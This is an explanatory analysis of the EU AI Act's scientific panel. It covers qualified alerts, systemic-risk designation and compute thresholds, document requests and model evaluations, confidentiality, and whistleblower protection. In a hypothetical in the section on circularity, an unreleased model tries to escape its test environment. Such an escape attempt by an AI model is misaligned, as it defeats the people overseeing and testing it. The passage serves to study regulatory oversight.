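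The Future of Life Institute wanted the AI Office to publish a summary of each decision on an alert, and ICCL wanted it to publish its decisions on the panel's requests, with reasons. The final text includes neither proposal. Uuk found that the 2026 draft on evaluations also had no rules on publishing their outcomes. The public might therefore never learn that an alert existed, whether or not it led to an evaluation.

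Some secrecy is justified. Publishing an alert about a way to make a model help with biological weapons could show people how to do it. Removing the company's name would not always conceal its identity, because so few companies build frontier models that a description of the test results might identify it. A better rule would require a short notice after the AI Office had decided, giving the subject of the alert, the outcome and the reasons. The notice would be delayed where disclosure would be dangerous.

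Until then, the panel has a partial way around the problem. If the AI Office closed an alert and members still thought they were right, they could write an opinion on the same risk, which the secretariat would have to publish unless one of the exceptions applied. The opinion could not reveal confidential information, but it could state the members' general conclusion.

### The enforcement gap of 2025–2026

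The Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models until it gained full investigative powers, Bertuzzi reported on 23 July 2025 in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It considered that the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025 to assess systemic risks and models' capabilities, even with few formal tools. Bertuzzi described this interim arrangement as key to encouraging companies to sign the voluntary code of practice before fines became possible.

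However, the panel did not exist for the first ten of those twelve months. The call for experts was still open in July 2025, so the Commission must have known that no expert could send an alert in August. The procedure had been ready since 30 March 2025, when the Implementing Regulation entered into force.

Even in the last two months, an alert would have had a doubtful legal basis because Article 90 did not yet apply. The panel could have warned the AI Office about a model, and the Office could have questioned the provider, but the Commission could not have used its new powers to make the provider answer.

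## How an alert can lead to a model being designated as a systemic risk

An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk. The provider must then meet the obligations in Article 55, even if it trained the model with less computing power than the Act requires to presume systemic risk.

### The routes into the class

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities under point (a), or if the Commission decides under point (b) that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

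The first route normally starts with the provider. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets condition (a), or after it learns that the model will. Companies plan their computing before they train a large model, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The provider may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts these arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

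The second route exists because a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. According to Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and decisions on individual models should complement them. If the European Commission learns of a model with systemic risks that the provider has not reported, Article 52(1) also allows it to designate the model.

The Commission must also update the threshold by delegated act when technological changes make this necessary. A delegated act is secondary law that the Commission adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the original figure.

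### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company releases a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed to process the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

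This is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The company could have trained the same model on almost 24 trillion tokens without exceeding the threshold.

The estimate covers only the main training run, but Recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate many answers and learn from the better ones. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates in this stage, and six more for each token it then learns from. If the example model learned from everything it generated, each token would take 8 × 70 billion, or 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP. About 6.6 trillion such tokens would use up the remaining 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew only the size of the model and its main data set would miss this compute.

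Estimates can also be too high. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, and the formula should include only those. An observer who counted all 700 billion parameters in a model, not knowing that only 70 billion were active at a time, would estimate 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the provider had failed to notify the Commission.

Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, adds another uncertainty. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that a provider must include the original model's compute when counting that of a distilled version. This closes a loophole for companies that shrink their own models, but a company that distills a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used.

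If the panel suspects that the model's training compute actually exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it can send an alert on that ground, which raises the question of whether the provider broke its duty to notify. If the total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the case for designation depends on other evidence.

### The Annex XIII criteria

When the Commission decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, it must take into account seven criteria, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces. The right-hand column applies them to the example, using only invented figures.

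| Point | Criterion | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | number of parameters | 70 billion |
| (b) | quality or size of the training data | 15 trillion tokens, carefully filtered |
| (c) | training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy | about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) | types of input and output, and the state of the art for each | text and computer code |
| (e) | benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | completes 58% of a set of day-long software tasks |
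| (f) | reach in the internal market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | 12,000 business users |
| (g) | number of registered end-users | 3 million |

The annex does not weight the criteria or set a threshold for meeting them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which gives the Commission considerable discretion. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* counts only one criterion as connected to compute, but the first three overlap. For an ordinary language model, multiplying the number of parameters (a) by the number of training tokens (b) and then by six gives roughly the training compute (c). All three describe what the company put into the model, and none of them looks exceptional in the example.

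The best evidence for an alert comes under point (e). If the best available model completes 62% of the same software tasks and an older model above the threshold completes 25%, the example model is close to the frontier despite its small training budget. The European Commission writes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. Panel members should therefore test the model with tools such as a web browser and a command line, as well as on exam questions.

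Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a more systematic comparison for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Hobbhahn has since joined the panel. According to the summary in the centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the evaluator chooses a varied set of benchmarks and weights each one using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the common pattern in many scores. The weighted scores are added together, and a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if its total is higher than that of a reference model chosen by the enforcement authority.

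This calculation does not use compute, so the 70-billion-parameter model would be assessed like any other. But the proposed benchmarks include HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and other tests on which strong models now score near the maximum. The AI Office would need harder tests to distinguish frontier models from merely good ones. A single score could also hide a model's excellent ability to find software flaws if the model is mediocre at most other things.

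Point (f) offers a different argument, because the example model has 12,000 business users in the Union and is therefore presumed to have a high impact on the internal market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and discusses risks that grow with it, such as the effects of bias in a widely used model.

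An alert based only on popularity would still be weak, because the Act's definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities, and a customer-service model with modest capabilities can have 10,000 business users. Reach is better used to support evidence of capability. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice considered the link to capabilities the core of the definition. In a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

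*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the criteria to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Its developers used about 10^24 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it under Article 51(1)(b), partly because of its specific inputs and outputs. Point (d) of the annex supports this by giving biological sequences as an example.

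Only a general-purpose model can be designated as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions for models that show significant generality without meeting this test, but it treats a model that can only simulate weather or physical systems as out of scope. A protein model would also be out of scope unless it could do a wide range of distinct tasks.

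### From the alert to the decision

The AI Office has two weeks to handle an alert, but Article 52 sets no deadline for designating a model. After an alert about the example model, the Office could first ask the company for its training records and test results, or evaluate the model, and the Commission could decide months later.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can submit its arguments with its notification, but Article 52 has no corresponding step for a provider that the Commission wants to designate under paragraph 4. General EU law largely makes up for this, because Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to a hearing before an EU institution takes an individual measure against them. The provider of the example model could argue that it had accidentally trained the model on some of the test questions, that a much weaker model does as well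 on new ones, or that most of its 12,000 business customers had stopped using the service.

A designation has several effects:

- The provider takes on the Article 55 duties, which include adversarial testing of the model and protection of its physical infrastructure.
- It can show compliance through the Code of Practice or harmonised standards. Otherwise it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses, as Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* sets out.
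- A free and open-source licence no longer exempts it from the documentation duties.
- The model goes onto a list that the Commission must publish and keep up to date, subject to trade secrets.

These duties are less effective for a model whose weights are already public. The company can still test it and report incidents, but securing the original files doesn't secure the copies on other people's computers. The panel would need to send its alert before the release, or very soon after, for designation to help much.

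Fine-tuning creates another gap. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, which is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. A small firm could add a dangerous capability with far less compute and remain outside the provider rules. The Commission would then have to address its decision to the original developer, which may have had no part in the change.

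A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation at least six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

This procedure suits a model that has fallen behind the best models. The standard rises as those models improve, so a year of progress elsewhere could be a good reason to remove the example model from the class. An error in the original decision does not count as a new reason, so a provider that thinks the decision was wrong would have to challenge it in the EU courts, normally within two months.

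### The reference to ground (a) in Article 52(4)

Article 52(4), which covers designation, appears to contain a mistake. It lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert, but the only alerts it refers to are those under point (a) of Article 90(1), which concerns a concrete risk. It does not refer to point (b), which concerns whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

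Read literally, this paragraph does not allow the more relevant kind of alert to lead to designation. Ground (a) also fits poorly with the Annex XIII criteria on which the Commission must base its decision. Those criteria cover a model's size, capability and reach, and an alert on ground (a) can describe a serious danger without addressing any of them.

The reference to point (a) already appears in an earlier draft of the Act, in Algolia's *Article 52b*, where the alerts article had only a bracketed title and no number. It is therefore not a slip from the final renumbering. The legislators also did not change it when they amended the Act in July 2026. They may have wanted only alerts about real dangers to lead to designation, although nothing in the recitals suggests this. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Recital 113 describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models it should possibly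 classify, which is the purpose of ground (b).

Article 52(4) refers only to alerts on ground (a), but in most cases this will not matter. Article 51(1)(b) allows a decision after "a qualified alert" without specifying a ground. Both articles also let the Commission act on its own initiative, so if an alert on ground (b) persuades the Commission, it can use the evidence to designate the model that way.

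If the Commission's decision cited an alert on ground (b) as its only legal trigger, the provider could argue in court that Article 52(4) did not allow the designation. The Commission can avoid this argument by stating that it acts on its own initiative and has considered the alert. The panel can help by relying on both grounds whenever it has evidence of a specific danger. Without such evidence, it should still send the alert on ground (b) and address each Annex XIII criterion, so that the Commission has the material to act on its own initiative.

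### How well training compute tracks capability

How often the panel needs to correct for the threshold depends on how many capable models fall below it. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It still prefers compute for now as a test of whether a model is general-purpose, because compute combines model size and data size in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

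Training compute gives a regulator some indication of the best performance to expect from a model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated, for each of six tasks, the score that the better models reach at a given level of pre-training compute. The study fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. The limits stayed comparatively stable on four tasks but were less dependable on the other two. On those four tasks, a model with little training compute is unlikely to score much higher than expected. However, models with similar compute still differed widely in their scores.

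Part of the difference comes from how companies train their models after the first stage. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared 19 open models and found that the type of training, such as training for extended reasoning, predicted success better than size did. The sample was small and the study covered only one kind of task, and size is not the same as compute, but the result suggests that the parameter count in Annex XIII should carry little weight.

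Reasoning models weaken the link further, because they can improve an answer by spending more compute when someone uses them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simplified formula:

accuracy ≈ f(α log C_train + β log C_test)

C_train is the training compute, C_test is the number of tokens the model generates while answering, and α and β measure how much each contributes to accuracy. If a company cuts training compute by a factor of k, the model can keep the same accuracy by generating k^(α/β) times as many tokens. If α and β are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute needs 100 times as many tokens. If α is twice β, it needs 10,000 times as many, which few users would pay for. The formula also has limits, because a small model cannot solve some problems however many tokens it generates.

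*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The first figure is ten times the EU threshold, while the second is a tenth of it. Article 51 counts only training compute, and no Annex XIII criterion mentions the compute used to run a model. However, the panel can report a model's scores at several spending levels under point (e) of that annex. A score that costs €10,000 per task to achieve matters little for ordinary fraud but could matter a great deal for an attack on a power grid.

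Training compute figures are also hard to check. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two methods, one based on the hardware a company used and one on the model's parameters. It discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check reported compute. In November 2026, an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

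### Expert alerts as a correction

Expert alerts are valuable mainly because experts can look at what a model does. They can notice a small reasoning model that matches frontier models, or a company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the rules. They can also question a declared compute figure if the model performs far better than expected for that amount of compute.

A numerical threshold can apply earlier than an alert, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute because regulators can measure it objectively and act before a model exists. It also rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. An alert based on testing usually has to wait until outsiders can use the model, and good results on the panel's tests would not prove the model safe.

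A compute threshold also makes it easier for companies to plan. The provider of the example model can easily calculate its compute, but cannot predict whether 31 experts will consider the model equivalent to frontier models. This uncertainty is tolerable if designation imposes duties only for the future, which is presumably the case because Article 52 does not backdate them. It would be more serious if the panel sent alerts about many ordinary models.

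An alert can bring a capable model that falls below the compute threshold into the systemic-risk class, but it cannot remove a weak model that the threshold wrongly includes. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are well behind the frontier. Their providers must convince the Commission that the models don't belong in the class, or wait for it to raise the threshold. Better algorithms, however, are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let companies build capable models with less compute.

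No single threshold can satisfy both. The Commission could raise the threshold so that it mainly catches the largest training runs, and designate the few efficient models below it individually. That would bring the number of providers covered closer to the 5 to 15 that the code's drafters had in mind. But it would also make the panel much more important, and would make sense only if the panel could find and test those models quickly. If several alerts described the same kind of model, such as small reasoning models that use a lot of compute when they run, the Commission should change the general rule instead of designating them one by one.

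### No known designation so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced the designation of any model, either after an alert or on its own initiative. The Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting mentions no alert.

Some models are already classified as systemic risks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These models were presumably classified through the compute presumption. A future designation should appear on the Commission's public list, but Article 52 does not require the list to show whether a model is there because of its compute, an alert or the Commission's own initiative.

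## How the panel obtains information about a model

The best evidence about a model is often in its provider's files, but the scientific panel cannot make a company hand anything over. Members can send questions to companies such as OpenAI or Google, which are free to ignore them. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law can interrupt AI agents, points out that compulsory access depends on the Commission. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider and show them to three panel members. Under Article 92, it can appoint members to test the model on its behalf.

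### Requesting documents under Article 91

The Commission "may" send a provider a request for information after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation set out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors for a task.
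2. At least one-third of the members, or 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur names the three members involved and states the purpose. The request must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from doing the task, and that it covers no more material, in no more detail, than the task needs.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the two weeks start again if the Office asks for more information.
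5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
6. The rapporteur promises in writing to use the information solely for the stated purpose, and describes how the members will keep it safe.
7. The rapporteur and contributors get access through a secure system for a limited time, which the Office can extend if they justify it.

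The AI Office can stop the process even after the provider has answered, if it sees a reasonably foreseeable risk to data security or confidentiality. The two-week limit covers only the Office's assessment. If the Commission took another week to issue the request and gave the provider four weeks to reply, the rapporteur could wait seven weeks or more for the documents.

The Commission's own requests under Article 91(1) must concern documents that providers have to keep or information needed to check compliance. A request for the panel need only serve one of the panel's tasks. A rapporteur who was designing a benchmark could therefore ask for a company's unpublished test scores without suspecting it of anything. (Article 91(3) refers to the wrong paragraph of Article 68 for these tasks, but the Implementing Regulation refers to the right one.)

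WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool. The Office might therefore respond to the panel by asking the company informally. This could be faster, but the access procedure in Article 17 covers only information that the Commission has formally requested for the panel. It does not cover documents the Office already holds, or answers to questions that panel members contribute to the Office's own requests, as they did in autumn 2026. The Office could choose to share this material, but the panel has no procedure for demanding it.

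### Evaluating a model under Article 92

Article 91 provides access to documents but not to the model itself. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. If the aim is only to check a provider's compliance, the information gathered under Article 91 must first have proved insufficient. The panel cannot start an evaluation itself.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It must find most of them through an open call or a procurement procedure, but it can appoint panel members directly. This is a practical advantage of having a panel, because a specialist in cyberattacks could start work soon after a worrying model appeared.

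Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send the model questions and collect its answers, and access to source code. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. The Commission can request:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the provider runs the model;
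- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it;
- every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline. It can set a minimum speed so that a slow connection does not delay the tests. Where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it, the provider must switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, because it could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model on them.

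Access to the weights matters most for testing dangerous capabilities. A public chatbot may refuse to write attack software because of its safety training or a filter, so a tester learns little about what the model could do without them. With the weights, an evaluator can remove the safety training and measure the capability directly.

Such access is also a security risk, because nobody can take back stolen weights. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for the draft rules to do more for "model integrity and security". The final rules require the Commission to assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. A professor with only an ordinary university laptop should not qualify, but one with access to a secure facility could.

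The Commission also checks an expert's independence more closely than it does for panel membership. It must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, presumably because regular work could make the expert dependent on the Commission. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert, but a panel member with an acceptable declaration of interests could still be unsuitable for a particular evaluation. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

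An evaluation may conflict with a member's other work for the panel. For example, the Commission might appoint a member to test a model while she is drafting advice on whether that model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Under Article 7(4) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must assess whether the appointment could affect her ability to draft the advice independently, impartially and objectively. If so, it exempts her from that task and gives it to another member. The rule covers only tasks she already has, so whether she may later vote on an alert about the same model would depend on the general rules on conflicts of interest.

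A panel member who carries out an Article 92 evaluation would report her findings to the Commission, and her duty of confidentiality would generally prevent her from sharing the details with the other 59 members. The evaluation can therefore give the Commission excellent evidence without informing the rest of the panel.

### The circularity objection

Suppose eight members suspect that a company's unreleased model tried to escape from its test environment. They need the test logs to persuade 31 members to support an alert. They have to justify a request for the logs, but the best justification may be in the logs themselves. They also need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur, and their alert may imply that the Commission's own AI Office has missed something.

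Legally, this is not completely circular. The rapporteur does not have to show that the model is dangerous, only that the task requires the logs. A request needs 11 fewer votes than an alert, and even an alert requires only "reason to suspect". Recital 163 also describes requests for information as a way to equip the panel for its alerts, so the AI Office could hardly refuse a request because the panel had not yet sent an alert.

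The Office could still use the necessity test to refuse a request for logs, whether the members' evidence is strong or weak. If they already have strong evidence, the Office can reply that they could send the alert without the logs, so a refusal would not "prevent" their task. If the evidence is weak, the Office can call the request disproportionate. Careful drafting would help, because a rapporteur whose task is to establish how often the model attempted to escape, and whether older models did the same, can show that only the logs contain the answer.

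The more serious weakness is that the panel depends on the Commission to appoint a rapporteur. Members may start an alert whenever they like, but only an appointed rapporteur can request documents, and Article 7 provides only that the Commission "may" appoint one. The Commission clearly has the power to do so for an alert, because Article 68(3) lists alerts among the panel's tasks and its call for experts expressly mentioned rapporteurs for them. But it has no deadline and need not explain a refusal, and without a rapporteur even all 60 members together could not request a document.

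This would be easy to correct. The Implementing Regulation could require the Commission to appoint a rapporteur within two weeks whenever 20 members asked for one, and keep the current protection against conflicts of interest. *The Law of Stop* favours a larger change, giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and safety cases, contest findings and obtain answers from the supervising authority.

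### What members can find out for themselves

How much the objection matters depends on what members can learn without the Commission's help.

| Source | What it can provide | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models | the company's test results and the weaknesses it admits | tests that the company did not run or publish |
| Evaluations by outside organisations | results from people who did not build the model | evidence that the company redacted |
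| Members' own experiments | capabilities and behaviour of a released model | unreleased models, and abilities hidden by safeguards |
| Thematic hearings | evidence from several sides, with public conclusions | facts that witnesses must keep secret |

Experiments may provide enough information about a released model. In a hypothetical example, panel members give a new model 200 attempts at breaking into a simulated company network. It succeeds in 30, or 15%, while an older model succeeds in four, or 2%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 11–21% and 1–5%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The members have identified a concrete danger and compared the model with a less advanced one without seeing any internal documents. They can also share the full results with everyone who votes, which they could not do with documents obtained under Article 91.

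If the model refuses most of the test's tasks, panel members may underestimate its capabilities, and the provider might close their accounts for trying to misuse it. Neither problem arises if the model's weights are public.

Hearings are less useful when a company is reluctant to cooperate, because the Implementing Regulation does not give the panel power to summon witnesses. They could still help with questions that people outside the company can also answer, such as whether hospital security teams have seen attacks that appear to use a particular model.

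The objection is much stronger for unreleased models, which panel members cannot test, and for security inside the company. A system card may describe how a provider protects its weights, but outsiders cannot check whether staff follow the procedure. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that even the AI Office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient before it made its autumn requests. The panel can probably prepare a good alert about a public model, but for an unreleased one it will likely need help from the Commission, a cooperative evaluator or a whistleblower.

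### Confidentiality

Every member signed a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. Article 13 of the Implementing Regulation bars members from disclosing confidential information acquired through the panel or other activities under that regulation. They must also follow the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy and the Commission's security rules for classified and sensitive information. The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

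artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* contains a wider duty for everyone involved in applying the Act, which protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. Authorities must request only data that is strictly necessary and delete it once they no longer need it. The rules on evaluations extend these requirements to the experts the Commission appoints, so a member could not keep a private archive of test results in case a related question came up next year.

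These duties do not stop the panel from sending confidential evidence to the AI Office with an alert. A rapporteur's promise to use documents only for the stated purpose may be more of an obstacle. If she obtained them to design a benchmark and found signs of a serious danger, using them in an alert would arguably break that promise. She could avoid this by including possible alerts in the stated purpose from the start, if the AI Office accepted this as necessary. Otherwise she could at least point the Office to the relevant pages, since the Commission received the documents before she did.

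### Knowledge covered by a non-disclosure agreement

A non-disclosure agreement may cover what panel members learn when they test models in their other jobs. Neither Article 90 nor the Implementing Regulation releases them from such an agreement. Many of these agreements allow disclosures that the law requires, but the law never requires the panel to send an alert, so this exception would probably not apply.

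According to EUR-Lex's summary of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, disclosing a trade secret in breach of a contract is normally unlawful. Article 5, reproduced in *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, makes an exception for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. It makes another for protecting a legitimate interest recognised by law, and a panel member could argue that warning of systemic risks is such an interest. However, these exceptions block only the remedies in the directive, so the company might still sue for breach of contract.

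The Whistleblower Directive offers better protection. Under Better Regulation's *Article 21 Measures for protection against retaliation*, people who report a breach in accordance with the directive "shall not be considered to have breached any restriction on disclosure of information", provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission warned that people who broke an NDA to report a breach of the Act had no protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The directive covers both former and current work, and Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers lists contractors and self-employed people among those protected.

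The protection depends on what the member has learned:

- If a provider has left a failed safety test out of its risk assessment, the member can reasonably suspect a breach of Article 55 and report it.
- If the provider has met all its duties and the model is still dangerous, there may be no breach to report, although the panel could send an alert about the same danger.
- If the risk arises only from a company's internal use of a model, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive applies.

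According to their guide, EU law must also govern the professional relationship. A member working in California under a Californian contract may therefore have no protection, whatever their nationality.

An alert is also an awkward way to make a protected report. The member would have to persuade 30 colleagues. The directive protects reports made through recognised channels, and a confidential discussion among 60 experts is not obviously one of them. Reporting a suspected breach directly to the AI Office through its whistleblower tool would be safer. The Office could then demand the documents itself, since the member's NDA does not bind it.

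If the company has not broken the law, the member could suggest that the AI Office make a general request, such as for all of the company's cyber tests since June. This carries some risk, because an NDA may forbid using the information as well as disclosing it. Agreeing on an exception before the work starts is better. The Commission could ask members to sign new testing agreements only if the agreements allow confidential reports to the AI Office about serious risks, whether or not the company has broken the law.

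## Help for national authorities

The panel's members also work for market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems in their countries. Small authorities may have nobody who has tested a general-purpose model, and it would be wasteful for 27 countries to hire the same specialists. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, illustrates how pooling can reduce staffing needs. The Commission wanted the AI Office to take over the supervision of certain AI systems and estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff, whereas national authorities would together have needed 117.

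### Single cases, joint investigations and disputes

Under Article 68(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, an authority can ask the panel for support with its own work. The panel can also help when several authorities investigate together under Article 74(11). According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the authorities or the Commission can propose a joint investigation into a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two member states, and the AI Office coordinates the investigation. The authorities keep all their powers, but panel members could write a single test for all of them so that results from, for example, Italy and Slovenia are comparable.

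The panel also supports the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure under Article 81. When an authority restricts an AI system or takes it off the national market, it must notify the Commission and the other member states. Authorities in other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If one objects, or if the Commission thinks the measure breaches EU law, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, normally within six months of the notification. If it was, every member state must restrict the system, and if not, the first state must withdraw its measure.

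In such a dispute the panel advises the AI Office, not either of the authorities. Members who have already helped one of the authorities could therefore have a conflict of interest. Suppose three members helped the Maltese authority find a fault in a product, Malta banned it and France objected. If the same three then advised the AI Office, they would be reviewing their own work. The Commission has to consider such conflicts when it picks members for a task, so it could and should choose from the panel's other 57 members.

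### How an authority asks for help

An authority sends its request to the AI Office under Article 14 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation. The request must state its purpose and show that the panel's help is necessary and proportionate. It must also concern market surveillance under the AI Act, so an authority could not use the panel to prepare a case under data protection law.

The AI Office weighs the request against the panel's available capacity and the need to give all member states effective access to the experts. It has two weeks to decide after receiving the full request. As with alerts, the period starts again if it asks for more information. If it agrees, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. If it refuses, it must give the authority its reasons. There is no deadline for appointing the three members or for their advice, and Article 14 provides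 no appeal.

The panel as a body does not vote on requests or appointments. It cannot accept a request that the AI Office has refused or decline one that the Office has granted. Individual members can express interest in a task, and the Commission must consult them before appointing them.

The panel could have too few experts to meet demand. If each of the 27 EU states had one request open, the Commission would have to fill 81 places from 60 members, most of whom have other jobs. The Implementing Regulation does not specify how to share the experts fairly. The AI Office could prioritise a state that has never asked before, or the state that needs the help most. These approaches would often favour the same small countries, but they could favour different states if a small authority had already made several requests and a large one was making its first.

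The AI Office also needs the same experts for its own work, which gives it a reason to be strict about granting national requests. It must report to the AI Board on the panel's own requests for information, but not on national requests. Governments might therefore notice a pattern of refusals only if they compared their experiences. Publishing the number of requests and refusals each year would make such a pattern visible without revealing anything about an investigation.

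It is less clear whether other national bodies can call on the experts. Article 69 of the Act lets "Member States" do so, and the Implementing Regulation lists requests from member states separately among the secretariat's duties. But its Article 14 sets out a procedure only for market surveillance authorities. An equality body that wanted the panel's help with a discrimination case would probably have to persuade the market surveillance authority to ask.

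### What the help costs

Member states may have to pay for the experts' help, but the Commission has not published a fee. The original Article 69, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States*, left the structure and level of fees to the implementing act on the panel. The Commission adopted that act in March 2025 without including any fees.

In July 2026 the legislators dropped this requirement. Under the official text of the Digital Omnibus, states may have to pay the experts at a rate equivalent to what the Commission pays them. The new wording does not give a figure either. The Implementing Regulation refers to "the provisions in force at the Commission" and, in a recital, to an article of the EU's general financial rules. The Commission's call for experts did not include a daily rate.

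For example, if the rate were €500 a day and three members each spent ten days on a case, the fee would be €15,000. This is much less than a specialist's annual salary, but an authority with a small budget would want to know the fee before applying.

A single rate is simple, but Malta would pay as much as Germany for the same work. Under the original wording, the Commission had to take account of effective access for all member states when it set the fees, which could have justified a discount for small countries. The new paragraph leaves this out. It still provides only that states "may" have to pay, so the Commission could presumably waive the fee.

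It is also unclear who pays the members if the state does not. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but here the request comes from a national authority. On a literal reading, a member who helped an authority at no charge to the state would have no right to payment. The AI Office could avoid this by treating each request it approves as its own.

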